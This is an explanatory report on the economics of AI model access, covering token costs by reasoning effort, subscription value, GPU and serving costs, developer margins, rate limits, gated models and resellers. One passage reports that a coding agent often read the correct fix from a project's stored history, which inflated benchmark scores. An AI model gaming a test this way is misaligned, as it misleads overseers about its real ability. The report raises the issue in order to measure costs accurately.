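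Moon also ran two other models once on each problem, without setting the effort. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 of the 30 at 2.5 cents per correct answer, and Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at 21.6 cents. Using Fable instead of Terra cost $5.78 more and gave two more correct answers, or $2.89 for each. A customer who already had Terra's answers would pay Fable's full $6.47, or $3.24 for each extra correct answer. With only 30 problems, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

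*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared effort levels more widely, using eight models on four benchmarks. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On one set of software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from 27 cents to $1.24, partly because the agent made twice as many calls and each call was charged for processing the growing conversation. Turning reasoning off could also raise the cost. GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.6 times as much with no reasoning as at low effort, and averaged 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4.

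Models often solved more tasks at higher effort, but not always. On a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at the next level up, solving five new ones but failing eight it had solved before. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once, and a smaller test with four runs found such reversals about as often as chance would produce them.

Their alternative is to start at the lowest effort and move to the highest only if a check shows that the attempt failed. This matched or beat the success rate of always using the highest setting, at lower cost for most of the proprietary models. GPT-5.6 Sol costs 27 cents at the lowest effort and $1.24 at the highest, so starting low is cheaper if it succeeds on more than about 22 per cent of tasks, assuming that checking is free and hard tasks cost no more to attempt than easy ones. The approach suits programming,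 where tests can catch a failure, better than research summaries, which someone would have to read to check.

*Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, 2026) gives a reason to pay for more effort from the start. In this observational study, most first-run failures came from weak reasoning, which more effort or a stronger model prevents. A checking tool would not have caught most of them. If each failure takes half an hour of a programmer's time, the extra dollar for high effort is easy to justify.

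Cost per completed task is reliable only if the test of completion is reliable. In the original version of the software benchmark that Sun and colleagues used, an agent could find the correct fix in the project's stored history. GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9 per cent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 per cent at very high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the success rate at very high effort fell from 77.3 to 59.1 per cent. If the cost per attempt stayed the same, each solved task cost about 31 per cent more than a calculation from the original results would give.

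### Subscriptions

A subscriber pays a flat fee, so there is no token bill to check. An analyst can still work out what the same use would have cost at list price. Suppose a subscriber pays $200 a month and uses an agent heavily, and the list rates are the ones for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Use in the month | Tokens | List rate per million | List-equivalent value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cache reads | 500 million | $0.40 | $200 |
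| Cache writes | 10 million | $5.00 | $50 |
| Fresh input | 20 million | $4.00 | $80 |
| Output | 6 million | $20.00 | $120 |
| Total | 536 million | | $450 |

The subscriber's effective price is $200 divided by 536 million tokens, or 37 cents per million. Comparing that with the $4 list rate overstates the discount, because most of the tokens are cache reads, which cost only 40 cents per million at list. It is more informative to compare the fee with what the same use would cost at list prices. This subscriber pays 44 cents for each dollar of use at list price, a discount of 56 per cent.

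An analyst who has only a total token count can badly overestimate the cost. Pricing all the input at the $4 rate gives $2,240, about five times the correct figure. Screenshots of usage counters often lead to this mistake because cache reads make up most of the total.

Neither the list-equivalent value nor the effective price shows that the seller is subsidising the subscriber, because list price is not the seller's cost. Only an estimate of that cost could show whether 37 cents is below it. The heavy subscriber may also be unusual. If nine other subscribers each used a twentieth as much, worth $22.50 at list price, the ten would pay $2,000 in total for use worth $652.50. The seller could then make money on the plan even if it lost money on the heaviest user. The $450 also overstates what that user gained, because people with a flat fee run jobs they would not have paid for by the token.

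Subscribers who reach a usage limit may have to stop, wait or buy credits. If the heavy subscriber buys another $90 of use at list price, they pay $290 in total for $540 of use, and the ratio of payment to list price rises from 44 to 54 per cent.

These terms can change quickly. EvoLink, which sells access to other companies' models, reported that a promotion covering Claude Fable 5 on paid plans would end on 12 July 2026, and that subscribers would then pay for the model with credits at standard API rates. Anthropic's more expensive plans now cover some use of its Fable models within the weekly limit. A subscription price is therefore hard to interpret without its date and limits.

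Some plans count messages instead of tokens. According to Yotta Labs (2026), OpenAI includes GPT-6 Astra in its Pro, Business and Enterprise plans with a weekly or monthly cap on messages. At Astra's list price, a short question with 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would cost 7 cents, and a question about a 200,000-token document with a 5,000-token answer would cost $2.25. If each counts as one message, a subscriber who asks only the long questions can get about 32 times as much use, valued at list price, from the same cap as one who asks only the short ones.

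The best-known reports of heavy use are about companies. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* described businesses shocked by their AI bills in June 2026. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. That would be about an eighth of Anthropic's monthly revenue, at the annual rate of nearly $50 billion given in the article, and the claim is second-hand, so it needs better support before anyone relies on it. Axios also cited a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which 40 per cent reported AI cost savings below 10 per cent. Neither figure helps establish how much flat-fee subscribers use.

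Usage limits are indirect evidence at best. A seller might impose one because a few subscribers cost more than they pay, or because it is short of chips and wants to keep them for customers who pay by the token.

A company that buys subscriptions for its staff can measure how much their use varies if it keeps usage logs. Suppose it pays $200 a month for each of 100 employees, and the logs show ten heavy users and 90 who each use $22.50 of tokens a month at list price. The company pays $20,000 a month, but it would pay $4,025 if it kept the plan for the ten heavy users and paid by the token for the others.

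## Estimating the provider's cost and the resources used

Whether a seller loses money on a subscription or any other sale depends on what it spends to provide the service. An analyst can estimate this spending by adding up the cost of the chips and everything needed to run them, or by working down from the seller's accounts. Both methods depend on assumptions that can double or halve the estimate.

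### Building up the cost of a GPU-hour

Suppose a provider pays $40,000 for a GPU and its share of the server and network. The figures in this table are illustrative and are calculated as if the provider repaid a loan for each purchase in equal yearly instalments at 8 per cent interest.

| Cost | Assumption | Per year | Per hour |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Chip, server and network | $40,000 over five years | $10,018 | $1.14 |
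| Building and cooling | $18,000 over 15 years | $2,103 | $0.24 |
| Electricity | 1.5 kilowatts at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour | $1,051 | $0.12 |
| Staff, repairs and software | Flat allowance | $2,628 | $0.30 |
| Total | | $15,800 | $1.80 |

Hardware makes up nearly two-thirds of the $1.80 cost of a GPU-hour. Electricity makes up only 7 per cent, so doubling the price of power would raise the cost to $1.92.

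As with a commitment, dividing the $1.80 by utilisation gives the cost of a useful hour. Useful life and utilisation together change the result far more than any other input:

| Useful life | 90% used | 70% used | 50% used |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three years | $2.70 | $3.47 | $4.86 |
| Five years | $2.00 | $2.58 | $3.61 |
| Seven years | $1.71 | $2.20 | $3.07 |

The highest figure is nearly three times the lowest, for the same chip at the same purchase price.

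A provider can measure utilisation, but it has to forecast a chip's useful life, and the number of years in its accounts may not match the time for which the chip is worth running. An old GPU still earns money if it rents for more than its electricity, staff and repairs, which here cost 42 cents an hour. To be worth keeping in a full building, it also has to earn more than a newer chip would in the same space. SemiAnalysis found H100 contracts renewing at their original rates after two or three years, which suggests a long life, but those renewals happened during a shortage.

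A model company that rents its chips should replace the $1.80 with its own effective price per GPU-hour. That price includes the cloud company's profit, so the model company's resource cost is higher than the cost of the chips and power.

### From GPU-hours to tokens

The cost of a token is a machine's hourly cost divided by the number of tokens it processes in an hour, which has to be measured on real traffic. Reading the model's stored parameters from memory is slow, so providers group many requests and spread each read across them. PitchBook (2026) points out that this makes utilisation the main influence on real cost. A test with full groups will therefore underestimate the cost of a service whose customers arrive unevenly.

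DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published unusually complete figures for one day at the end of February 2025 in its *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview*. The models have long been out of date, but the calculation is still a useful one to follow. DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 machines, each with eight H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. It valued them at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour:

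226.75 machines × 8 GPUs × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072

Each machine processed about 73,700 input tokens a second, including cached text, or produced 14,800 output tokens a second. A machine cost $16 an hour, so input cost about 6 cents per million tokens and output about 30 cents. At those rates, the day's 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens cost about $87,100, which agrees with the total. This only checks the arithmetic, because DeepSeek probably calculated the speeds from the same day's records.

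DeepSeek then priced every token at the list rates for R1, its reasoning model:

| Tokens | Quantity | List rate per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cached input | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| Fresh input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,920 |
| Total | 776 billion | | $562,100 |

DeepSeek's own total was $562,027, and the difference comes from rounding the token counts. Subtracting the $87,072 cost leaves a profit of $474,955, which is 545 per cent of cost. Most companies state margins as a share of revenue, which here would be 84.5 per cent, so the 545 per cent figure is not comparable with another company's gross margin.

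DeepSeek said that its real revenue was much lower because its website and app were free, many tokens came from the cheaper V3 model, and customers got discounts at night. It did not publish the share of tokens in each category. At V3's list rates of $0.07, $0.27 and $1.10, the same tokens would have brought in about $281,000, a markup of 222 per cent. If only a third of those tokens had come from paying customers, revenue would have been about $93,500 and the markup 7 per cent, before any night discount.

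The cost is also uncertain. DeepSeek moved machines to research when few customers were online, so its estimate counts the average of 226.75 machines used by the service rather than the peak of 278. A company with no other work for the spare machines would have had to pay for all 278 around the clock, which would have raised the cost to $106,752 and lowered the theoretical markup to 426 per cent. The calculation also leaves out research, training and staff.

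### Anthropic's serving cost and margins

Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 makes a calculation from real revenue possible. In the first half of the year the company had revenue of $16.29 billion and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure. Of that, $2.38 billion went on serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The margin depends on which other costs the analyst subtracts:

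| Costs subtracted from revenue | Share of revenue left |
|---|---:|
| Serving paying customers | 85% |
| Serving, plus free use at its highest estimate | 81% |
| Serving, sales and marketing | 66% |
| Serving and half of research and development | 55% |
| Serving, sales and marketing, and half of research and development | 36% |
| All computing and infrastructure, but nothing else | 45% |

The drop from 85 to 66 per cent comes from $3.17 billion of sales, marketing and partnership costs, reported in Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing*. Most of that money went to the cloud companies that resell Claude. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a marketing cost. If Anthropic counted only what it received after those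 fees, its revenue would be about $13.6 billion and its margin after serving costs would be about 82 per cent. Comparing the 85 per cent with another developer's margin therefore requires checking how each company records resale.

OnlyCFO, a finance newsletter, calculated the 55 per cent figure by starting again from 85 per cent and moving half of research and development spending into the cost of sales, without subtracting the partner fees. It called the choice of half arbitrary. Its result implies that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on research and development, including staff. Moving each further quarter of that spending would lower the margin by about 15 percentage points, so moving all of it would leave a margin of 26 per cent.

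There is a good reason to count some research spending in the cost of supplying current customers. A company whose products last only months has to keep paying for new ones to maintain its sales. OnlyCFO notes that models released in the six months to September brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. But a fast-growing company's research mostly supports future sales, which should be larger than today's, so charging all of it to current customers overstates the cost of supplying them. Serving cost alone is the closest guide to the cost of answering one more request.

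Anthropic spent 55 cents of every revenue dollar on all its computing, which leaves 45 per cent. That spending figure is easily confused with the 55 per cent margin. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research company, notes that comparing revenue with total computing does not give a gross margin, because much of that computing never served a customer.

### Free use and the shared pool of chips

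Free users of Claude use chips but bring in no revenue. Tom's Hardware estimated that serving them cost at most $640 million in the first half of 2026, separate from the $2.38 billion spent on paying customers. It also reported that computing costs appear in all three of Anthropic's main expense lines, which suggests that the company counts free use under sales and marketing, as a way of winning customers. If so, the 66 per cent margin already includes the cost of free use, and subtracting it again would count it twice.

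Developers do not always present free use the same way. Anthropic's internal forecasts in 2025 covered only paying users and put its gross margin for 2024 at minus 94 per cent, or minus 109 per cent with free users included, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*. The forecast for 2028 was 77 per cent, or 75 per cent with free users. Anthropic passed both 2028 figures in the first half of 2026, if it still defines the margin the same way.

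The remaining computing is harder to divide. Anthropic runs its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware found no account of how it splits the cost between training, research and serving. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that the company sends capacity wherever it will be most productive. The same chip might serve customers and train a model at different times, and no invoice shows which work it was bought for.

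Suppose a company pays $100 million a month for 100 racks of chips. Customers need 60 racks during the 12 busy hours of the day and 20 during the 12 quiet ones, and researchers use the rest. If the company divides the cost by hours of use, the customers' share is $40 million. If it divides the cost by the racks customers need at the busiest time, their share is $60 million. If it says it bought the racks for research and sells only spare time, it could assign customers little more than the cost of electricity. With $200 million of revenue and the same total spending in each case, the margin is 80 per cent under the first rule, 70 per cent under the second and well over 90 per cent under the third.

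Each $1 billion of Anthropic's costs reclassified from research to serving would lower its 85 per cent margin by about six points. Tom's Hardware counts the cost of Anthropic employees using Claude to write code as research, although the chips do the same work as they would for a customer.

### Rising costs in the third quarter

Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half. Revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 to $1.72, according to Sacra, and Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed the change to $5.0 billion of more expensive short-term computing and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations.

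Anthropic did not publish how much more the short-term computing cost. A premium of about 50 per cent would explain the whole fall in revenue per dollar. At that premium, the capacity bought for $5.0 billion would have cost $3.3 billion at multi-year rates. This would have brought the total cost of computing to $8.2 billion, or one dollar for every $2.07 of revenue. The estimate assumes that Anthropic bought little short-term capacity in the second quarter. If it bought a lot, the premium explains less of the fall.

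Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* suggests that temporary discounts from SpaceX had run out. This is a plausible guess, because SpaceX charged Anthropic a reduced fee for the first two months of their contract. Either way, Anthropic's computing costs can rise without its chips becoming less efficient.

Price cuts affected the ratio as well. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 3.5 per cent of third-quarter revenue. Anthropic did not separate public price cuts from private discounts, so the figure cannot be used to measure how far its customers' rates had moved from the price list.

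PitchBook notes that a lower price can reflect better economics or a subsidy, and that a price list cannot show which. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and greater efficiency, "while preserving our margins". An outsider would need each model's serving cost to check the claim about margins, and Anthropic does not publish those costs.

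### The cost of one training run

Serving costs recur with every request, but a developer pays to train a model before it earns anything. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) sets out two main ways to estimate the cost of a single training run.

The estimate for owned hardware started with what the chips, servers and network were worth when training began. The equipment was assumed to lose value as newer chips offer more computing for the same money. The cost of the run was the value lost during the hours it used, plus electricity. The estimate for cloud rental was the number of chip-hours multiplied by a rental price.

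On owned hardware, GPT-4 cost about $40 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra about $30 million. At cloud prices, the figures in Stanford's 2024 AI Index, which drew on the same work, were $78 million and $191 million, making Gemini Ultra the more expensive model. Google designs its own chips and pays roughly what they cost to make, whereas the cloud price includes Google's profit, which probably explains much of the wider gap for Gemini. Rental prices suit developers that rent chips but overstate the cash cost for developers that own them.

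A newer estimate shows how much the cost of a training run depends on the hourly rate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in September 2025 that training xAI's Grok 4 took the equivalent of 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million, or $2 an hour. The same run would cost $443 million at the $1.80 rate calculated above, $578 million at SemiAnalysis's one-year contract price for March 2026, and $984 million at a list price of $4.00. The true range is wider because Epoch's estimate of the hours is also uncertain.

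Grok 4 is no longer a current model, and Anthropic's accounts do not show the cost of any single training run for Anthropic's newer models. They do show that Anthropic spent $6.57 billion on computing other than serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, so no run could have cost more than that within those six months. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use together cost at least $5.93 billion, and a single run would be only part of that.

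The final training run is often a small share of the cost of developing a model. DeepSeek's 2024 technical report on V3 gave a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million H800-hours at an assumed rent of $2 per hour. This figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many readers took it as the cost of creating the model. At the illustrative $40,000 per GPU, the 2,048 GPUs DeepSeek used would have cost about $82 million to buy. The run occupied them for about 57 days, so most of their value remained for other work. Cottier and colleagues found that research staff alone made up 29 to 49 per cent of development costs for the leading models they studied. Laws that use a training-cost threshold therefore need to specify which expenses to include and how to calculate them.

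### Opportunity cost when chips are scarce

The estimates so far count only the money a company spends. When chips are scarce, using them for research or donated credits also has an opportunity cost, the profit the company would have made from the customers it turns away.

Suppose a laboratory uses a GPU for an hour-long experiment. If the chip would otherwise have stood idle, the experiment costs about 12 cents in electricity. If the experiment displaces a customer who would have paid $6 for the tokens, and the laboratory saves $1 in partner fees, it costs $5 in lost profit. But if the laboratory can rent a replacement chip for $3, it can run the experiment and still serve the customer, so the cost falls to $3. When an experiment displaces a customer, its cost is the lower of the lost profit and the price of a replacement. During a severe shortage, there may be no replacement at any price.

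The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) quotes Anthropic's filing as describing "a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". In the first half of 2026, each dollar Anthropic spent on serving brought in an average of $6.84 in revenue, so a dollar of research computing could have cost several dollars in lost sales. The average probably overstates the loss, because the customers who went without may have been less willing to pay than those Anthropic served, and some may only have delayed their purchases.

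A chip shortage also weakens the link between price and cost. In an article reposted on the economist DeLong's newsletter, SemiAnalysis argues that during one, a developer with leading models can charge for the value of the work, whatever the marginal cost. A high price is then poor evidence of a high serving cost. A service might keep the same price for months while its margin doubles.

### Testing whether a price is below cost

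Competition law addresses prices below cost because a large company might accept losses to drive out rivals and then raise prices. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the US Supreme Court required a plaintiff to prove that prices were below an appropriate measure of cost and that the seller was likely to recover its losses later. The Court did not decide which measure was appropriate. Many American courts use average variable cost, meaning the costs that rise with output, divided by the number of units sold. In the European Union, the *AKZO* judgment of 1991 treats a dominant company's prices below average variable cost as abusive. Prices above that level but below average total cost are abusive if they are part of a plan to eliminate a competitor.

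These tests are awkward to apply to AI computing because the same chip can be a fixed cost for one company and a variable cost for another. Suppose two companies sell GPU time at $1.50 an hour. The first committed money years in advance to own its chips. Its total cost is $1.80 an hour, but at most 42 cents of that varies with use, covering electricity and some of the staff and repair costs. It passes the variable-cost test because its price is well above its average variable cost. The second has more flexibility because it rents chips by the month, at $2.35 an hour, and can return them. Nearly all its cost is therefore variable, and it fails the test at the same price.

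Average avoidable cost reduces this difference. It includes everything the seller would have saved over a period by not making the sales in question. If the chip owner bought 1,000 extra GPUs to supply the cheap service, their purchase price counts as avoidable, even though it became a fixed cost once the owner paid.

The estimate also depends on whether to include lost profits. If the owner could have rented its chips to someone else for $2.35 an hour, an economist would say that selling at $1.50 cost it 85 cents an hour. American courts have been reluctant to accept this argument. In *United States v. AMR* (2003), the government accused American Airlines of adding cheap flights to drive out small rivals, and a federal appeals court rejected the government's cost tests. One of those tests in effect checked whether the airline had given up profits it could have made. Such a rule would detect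 some losses that the variable-cost test misses, but it would also make it risky for any company to charge less than the highest price it could get.

Anthropic's 85 per cent margin is strong evidence that it did not price its service as a whole below serving cost in the first half of 2026, but it does not rule out a loss on one model, one large contract or the heaviest subscribers. A court assessing a subscription plan would need the plan's total revenue and the cost of serving all its users, not only the heaviest.

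### Internal use valued at list price

AI developers also use their own models, and no money changes hands when they do. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days.

This is a list-equivalent value. It shows that a typical researcher there uses more AI in one day than the heavy subscriber in the earlier example used in five months, but not what OpenAI spent. If serving cost 15 cents for each dollar at list price, close to the ratio in DeepSeek's theoretical calculation, the day's use would cost OpenAI about $360, though OpenAI's own ratio could be higher or lower. If the chips would otherwise have served customers paying 20 per cent below list, the lost revenue would be $1,920, less any costs saved.

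Multiplying the $2,400 median by the number of researchers could also badly understate the company's total internal use, because a few researchers running large teams of agents could account for most of the computing.

Comparing dollar figures over time requires knowing the prices used to calculate them. If OpenAI halved its token prices and researchers kept using the same number of tokens, the daily figure would fall to $1,200 with no change in the work. If researchers switched to a model that was ten times as expensive, the figure would rise to $24,000 for the same number of tokens. Some internal models may have no public price, so someone has to choose a price for them. Token counts by model, with cached input shown separately, would let an outsider remove the effect of prices, though they would not show how much useful research the tokens produced.

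## Measuring what a buyer can do with discounted access

If two laboratories each spend $100,000 on the same model, and one pays the list price while the other has a 60 per cent discount, the second gets 2.5 times as many tokens. The multiple is one divided by the share of the list price that the buyer pays, here 0.4. It rises to 5 at 80 per cent off and 10 at 90 per cent off, so an outsider who can't tell whether a discount is 80 or 90 per cent may be wrong about the quantity by a factor of two.

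A bill doesn't show most of the conditions that must hold for the discounted laboratory to do 2.5 times as much work. The laboratory must use the same model in the same way, be able to run its requests fast enough, and have permission for the work it wants to do.

### Versions, settings and tools

A model's behaviour can change while its name and price stay the same. OpenAI offers snapshots of GPT-6 Astra, which are fixed versions that keep the model's behaviour consistent. A customer who uses only the general name may get different results from the same prompt a few months later.

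The reasoning setting can affect a buyer's cost more than the discount does. On the software tasks that Sun and colleagues ran, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.24 at the highest effort and 27 cents at the lowest, both at list price. A 60 per cent discount would cut the highest-effort cost to 50 cents, still nearly twice the lowest-effort cost at list price. Two buyers may therefore use the same number of tokens, one on many quick attempts and the other on a few careful ones.

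Buyers can also pay for speed. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 runs up to 2.5 times as fast for double the token price. If its discount covers fast mode, the discounted laboratory pays $6.40 per million input tokens for the faster service, while its rival pays $8 for standard speed.

Access to tools widens the difference further. Through OpenAI's own service, GPT-6 Astra can search the web, run code and operate a computer. A customer who reaches a model through another company's software, or whose security staff have switched these tools off, may only be able to exchange text with it.

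### Limits on how fast a customer can buy

Sellers cap the number of tokens a customer can use each minute, and the cap often depends on past payments. OpenAI has three paid tiers (Build, Launch and Grow) and moves a customer up as its total credit purchases pass set thresholds. According to the software vendor Respan, a new customer on the Build tier can use 1 million tokens a minute on flagship models, and a customer that has bought $500 of credits can use 40 million. The first $500 therefore raises the cap fortyfold as well as paying for tokens. Willison's *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates* (2025) listed five earlier tiers, which customers reached by spending between $5 and $1,000.

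OpenAI bases its tiers on purchases, so a researcher working on donated credits may stay on a low tier no matter how much the credits are worth at list price.

Anthropic once had a similar tier system. An older version of its *Rate limits* page required customers to buy $5 to $400 in credits to move up. Under the current policy, described in Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, deposits and purchases don't raise a customer's tier. Anthropic assigns tiers by usage history and account standing, so past spending probably still helps, but a new customer can't move up quickly by buying credits.

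Anthropic also caps monthly spending on its standard tiers. The last column below shows how long a customer using Fable 5.2 at full speed would take to reach the cap, at list price and without caching. The caps and limits come from the current version of Anthropic's *Rate limits*.

| Tier | Monthly spending cap | Input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute | Time to reach the cap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
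| Start | $500 | 500,000 | 100,000 | About 1 hour |
| Build | $1,000 | 1.5 million | 300,000 | About 42 minutes |
| Scale | $200,000 | 4 million | 800,000 | About 52 hours |

The monthly cap is the tighter limit for anyone who wants to run Fable continuously. Customers on a fourth, custom tier have no cap and negotiate their limits.

Rate limits can cancel most of a discount. Suppose two customers, one paying list price and the other getting 60 per cent off, have no spending cap but keep the Scale tier's per-minute limits. Each has $600,000 for a project that must finish in a week, and uses five input tokens for every output token. The customer paying list price can buy 7.5 billion output tokens and has just enough time to use them. The discounted customer can afford 18.75 billion, but the per-minute limits allow only 8.06 billion in a week. It therefore gets 7.5 per cent more tokens rather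 than 150 per cent more, and has about $342,000 left over.

Customers can process more input within the same limit by caching it. Anthropic doesn't count cache reads towards the input limit on the standard settings, so a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute and 80 per cent of its input cached can process 10 million. The published limits are maximums, and Anthropic doesn't guarantee that a customer will reach them when the service is busy.

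### Models that require approval

OpenAI warns that reaching a higher tier does not give a customer access to all its models, and that some models have their own requirements.

The security laboratory in an earlier example had one such permission, to use Claude Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the November 2026 versions of Mythos and Fable as the same underlying model. The two still cost the same, but Anthropic sells Mythos only to organisations it has vetted for cybersecurity or life sciences work.

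When Fable's safeguards flag a request, Anthropic normally reroutes it to Claude Opus 4.8 if it concerns cybersecurity and to Claude Opus 5 if it concerns biology. A customer with a 60 per cent discount on Fable can send 2.5 times as many such requests for the same money, but the weaker Opus models will answer them.

How much ability the safeguards remove depends on the work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by agents, the safeguards made almost no difference: Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3 per cent. On two cybersecurity tests, CVE Rediscovery and CyScenarioBench, Mythos scored 89.6 and 76.3 per cent. Anthropic published no Fable 5.2 score for either, so outsiders can't tell from these results how large the gap is in cybersecurity, where it matters most.

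Approval also changes what a customer gets from models that anyone can buy. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, organisations in its Cyber Verification Program get Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards. Two companies can pay the same price for Opus 5.5, and one can get a refusal where the other gets a working answer. Anthropic's vetting resembles the customer-identity checks that some rules require of sellers, but it determines what the model will do as well as who may buy it.

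Approval comes with conditions and can lapse. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos and Fable use for 30 days for safety monitoring, which some organisations' own rules may forbid. Anthropic also had to suspend Mythos 5 in 2026 because of export controls, then restored it for some US organisations once the government approved. A series of prices would not have shown the data retention or the suspension.

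### Deals at a symbolic price

Some public bodies have the opposite problem, a price so low that it is uninformative. In August 2025 the US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, announced several AI agreements under its OneGov programme. OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise to executive-branch agencies for $1 per agency for a year, and Google offered Gemini for Government at 47 cents per agency through 2026. In September, xAI offered its Grok models at 42 cents per agency for 18 months. On those terms, OpenAI's offer ended in August 2026 unless renewed, and xAI's runs until March 2027.

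Suppose an agency with 10,000 employees gets such a deal, and a similar product normally costs $40 per person a month. The list-equivalent value is $4.8 million a year, but the agency records only $1 in spending. According to the discount formula, the agency would get 4.8 million times as much access per dollar as an ordinary customer. That ratio is meaningless because each employee can use only as much as the plan allows.

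The number of people who use the product is more informative. If 2,000 of the 10,000 employees use it, that use is worth $960,000 at the normal price. If the agency then keeps those 2,000 accounts at a renewal price of $25 a month, it pays $600,000 in the second year. Measured by spending, AI use would appear to grow from $1 to $600,000, although only the price had changed. Averaged over both years, each of those accounts costs $12.50 a month, a more useful number for judging whether the first year was a bargain.

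The spending figure also doesn't show which models the deal covers, what limits apply, or whether the agency's security officials have approved the product for sensitive information. An agency that pays a dollar for a chatbot may get little from it if staff can use it only for public documents.

Universities usually pay a low but more than symbolic price for model access. In 2025 California State University agreed to pay OpenAI about $17 million over 18 months to cover roughly 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. That is about $1.80 per person a month, compared with $20 for an individual ChatGPT Plus subscription. If a quarter of those people used the service, the university paid about $7.20 a month per active user. The two products also had different limits and features, so the gap between $7.20 and $20 is not purely a discount.

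### Capability per dollar

Buyers with no special deal also get much more capability per dollar than they used to. Demirer and colleagues grouped models by their score on the Intelligence Index, a composite of eight benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and tracked the cheapest model in each group. The price of capability equal to GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. They reported about the same drop in the 2026 version of the study, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*.

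A 60 per cent discount looks small compared with that fall. If the decline had been steady, a buyer at list price could have matched the discount by waiting a little over three months. Open-source models also cost about 87 per cent less than closed ones with the same score, which gives a buyer 7.7 times as many tokens for the same money. Yet open-source models accounted for only about 25 per cent of tokens by December 2025. Either the index does not measure something that customers value, or customers distrust the cheaper models.

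Over 2025, the average price customers paid per token hardly changed. Input tokens stayed near $1 per million, and output tokens mostly between $2 and $4. Meanwhile, customers kept moving to better models, and the index score of the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44. Spending per token is therefore a poor measure of capability, since the same price bought a better model in December than in January.

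How much better a model the buyer can get with a discount depends on where the buyer starts. Across 152 models, Demirer and colleagues found that each extra point on the index's 100-point scale was associated with a price about 3.9 per cent higher. At that rate, a buyer with a 60 per cent discount could choose a model about 23 points higher for the same money. This estimate is rough, because scores alone explained only a tenth of the variation in prices, and other versions of the calculation give about 18 to 32 points.

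The price data have several blind spots:

- **Private discounts.** The study relied on the prices posted on OpenRouter, which leave out negotiated rates.
- **Caching.** OpenRouter did not report cached tokens, so the average leaves out cache discounts. If the cached share of input had risen from nothing to half over the year, at a tenth of the normal price, customers would have paid 45 per cent less per input token while the published average stayed flat.
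- **Tokens per task.** If a newer model costs a thousandth as much per token but uses ten times as many, the cost of a task has fallen only a hundredfold.
- **Who the customers are.** OpenRouter's users are mostly small software developers, and nearly half of the traffic was programming. Large companies that buy directly are underrepresented.
- **Permission.** A restricted model has a list price, but most buyers can't pay it.

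OpenRouter's staff can see more. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) used the platform's records of individual requests, so their measure of cost could allow for caching. But they saw only traffic through OpenRouter and had no access to the text of the requests, so they could not check whether the answers were good.

Demirer and colleagues also estimated that when a price falls by 10 per cent, customers buy slightly over 10 per cent more tokens. If that held for large discounts, a discounted buyer would use far more tokens than one paying list price but spend about as much, so comparing their spending would not show the difference in use. But the estimate comes from daily price differences between companies hosting the same model, so it mostly reflects customers switching hosts.

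### When the service does not match the model

All these calculations assume that the buyer gets the model named on the bill. Three studies in 2026 tested this assumption for resellers and hosts, and each found mismatches.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined unofficial services that claim to pass requests on to well-known models. They identified 17 such services, used in 187 academic papers, and tested three popular ones on eight models each. For each of the 24 combinations, they compared the answers with the genuine model's "fingerprint", its pattern of responses to chosen prompts. Eleven failed this test, and three more differed substantially. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 per cent correctly through Google and about 37 per cent through each of the three services.

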